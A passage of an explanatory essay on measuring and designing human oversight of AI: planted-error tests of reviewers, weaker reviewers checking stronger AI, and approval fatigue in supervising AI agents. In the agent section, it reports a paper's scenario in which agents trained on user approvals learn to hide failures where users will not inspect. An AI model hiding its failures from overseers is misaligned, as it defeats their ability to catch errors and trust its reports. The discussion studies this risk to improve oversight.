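An office could do the same with AI advice. It would take cases whose right answer is known, attach wrong advice to some and correct advice to others, and mix them into the normal workload. Without the correct advice, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting all of it. A separate group would judge the same cases without advice. The office would also have to intercept the decisions on these cases before they take effect, so that nobody loses a job or custody of a child because of the test.

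The number of planted errors needed to estimate a catch rate *c* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c)/m²

| What the office wants to know | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|
| A catch rate near 20%, to within 10 points | 62 |
| A catch rate near 20%, to within 5 points | 246 |
| A catch rate near 50%, to within 5 points | 385 |
| The difference between two groups' catch rates (both near 20%), to within 5 points | 492 per group |

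These numbers apply to each category separately. Five types of error and two demographic groups make ten categories, and measuring each to within five points would take 2,460 planted errors in total. If the office plants one error in every 50 cases, reviewers would have to review 123,000 cases. EduPanel's analysis used 26 planted errors.

The formula also assumes that the results are independent, which they aren't if the same few people see all the errors. If each reviewer sees ten errors and results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1, the required sample size rises from 246 to about 467.

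Smaller tests can still disprove a bold claim. If a company says its reviewers catch 90% of errors but they catch only 15 of 30 planted errors, the claim is almost certainly false.

To compare demographic groups, the office can plant the same error in otherwise identical files and randomly vary the name. Reviewers then face equally difficult errors for both groups. Real files may differ between groups in ways that a changed name doesn't capture, though.

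Planting errors has two main weaknesses. First, it makes errors more common. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, planting one error in every 50 cases roughly doubles the rate that reviewers encounter. People find rare targets harder to notice, so the test may overestimate how many errors they catch in normal work. Second, reviewers who know about the test may check more carefully. This improves safety while the test continues, but it makes the result a poor guide to what would happen without it.

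Planted errors may also not resemble real ones. The AI tends to make mistakes on cases that people also find difficult, whereas a mistake inserted into an ordinary file may stand out. An office can use the AI's real past mistakes instead, but it only knows about those that somebody found, which are probably easier to spot than the rest. A thorough audit of a random sample of approved cases would find some of the harder ones.

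### When the reviewer is weaker than the AI

Reviewers may catch few planted errors because the AI is better at the task than they are. Suppose an AI correctly diagnoses 83% of a set of very hard cases, and physicians working alone 36%.

If physicians' errors were unrelated to the AI's, a physician reviewing 1,000 of these cases would correctly diagnose 61 of the 170 that the AI got wrong and misdiagnose 531 of the 830 that it got right. In about nine out of ten cases where only one of them was right, it would be the AI.

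A physician who always overrode the AI with their own diagnosis would lower accuracy from the AI's 83% to 36%. Perfect review would raise it to 89%, but in about 1,000 cases, the physician would have to find the 61 where they were right and the AI was wrong, among almost 600 where only one of them was right. If the cases the AI gets wrong are also harder for physicians, there would be even fewer than 61 to find.

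Bainbridge also described this problem in her 1983 paper on automation. Employers had installed a system because it did the job better than the operators, so the operators assigned to monitor it could not check in real time that it was working correctly. The EDPS quotes her as writing, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." She thought people could judge only whether the system's decisions seemed acceptable overall.

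That may be too pessimistic for work in which an answer is easier to check than to find. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease can still order the test that confirms it. A weaker reviewer can also check whether the AI's quotations match the patient's records, or notice that the patient has mentioned something missing from the records. In these cases the physician helps by checking particular facts, so a review screen on which they only mark whether they agree with the diagnosis makes poor use of their review.

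### Supervising AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or making payments, and often pause for their user to approve some of those steps. Approval can come too late if the agent has already done something irreversible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that stopping an agent or undoing its work may then be impossible, and that closer oversight reduces the benefit of an agent that works alone.

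Small risks also add up over many steps. If an agent takes 50 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being harmful, at least one will be harmful in 39% of tasks. If a user checks every action and catches 20.6% of the harmful ones, at least one still gets through in 33% of tasks. If the user caught 90%, that would fall to 5%.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users are badly placed to reach such a rate because they have to follow a fast stream of plans and actions while pursuing their own goals. Repeated requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Relying on the agent also erodes the skills people need to supervise it.

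The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything that reads well, the training rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim. An agent that can predict what a user won't inspect could hide its failures there. The risk is plausible, but the paper doesn't demonstrate the whole loop.

The position paper draws mainly on older automation research and early studies of AI use, so its central claim about lasting damage to people's skills is less certain than its slogan suggests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks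 the user to authorise actions as part of a plan already under way.

Their proposals fall into six groups, and the experiments on AI advice bear on some of them:

| Proposals | Examples | Evidence from experiments on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Users record their own view first, or answer a question such as what would change their mind | Mixed: physicians who decided first did worse in the heart-sound experiment |
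| Fewer, better-chosen decisions | The agent works within set limits and presents related changes together; software checks whatever needs no judgement | No direct test, though quotations that made checking easier helped fact-checkers |
| Monitoring of reviewers | Planted errors; alerts when approvals get faster but no less frequent | Planted errors measure a problem, and feedback may help |
| Training | Regular work without AI; practice in judging its output | Physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse with flawed advice |
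| Workload | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | No direct test |
| Role design | Reviewers with the right expertise, who don't benefit from approving | Small bonuses for accuracy helped only a little |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining these measures, but warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of checking well. Users can also plant tests for the agent, for example by asking it to summarise a file that no longer exists and seeing whether it reports that it can't.

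*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assumes that people can't approve every action in long tasks. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky and reversible an action is, and allows developers to relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This would save reviewers' attention for the decisions that matter most. But if developers judge reliability by how rarely users object, an agent with inattentive users will look more reliable than one whose users check its work.
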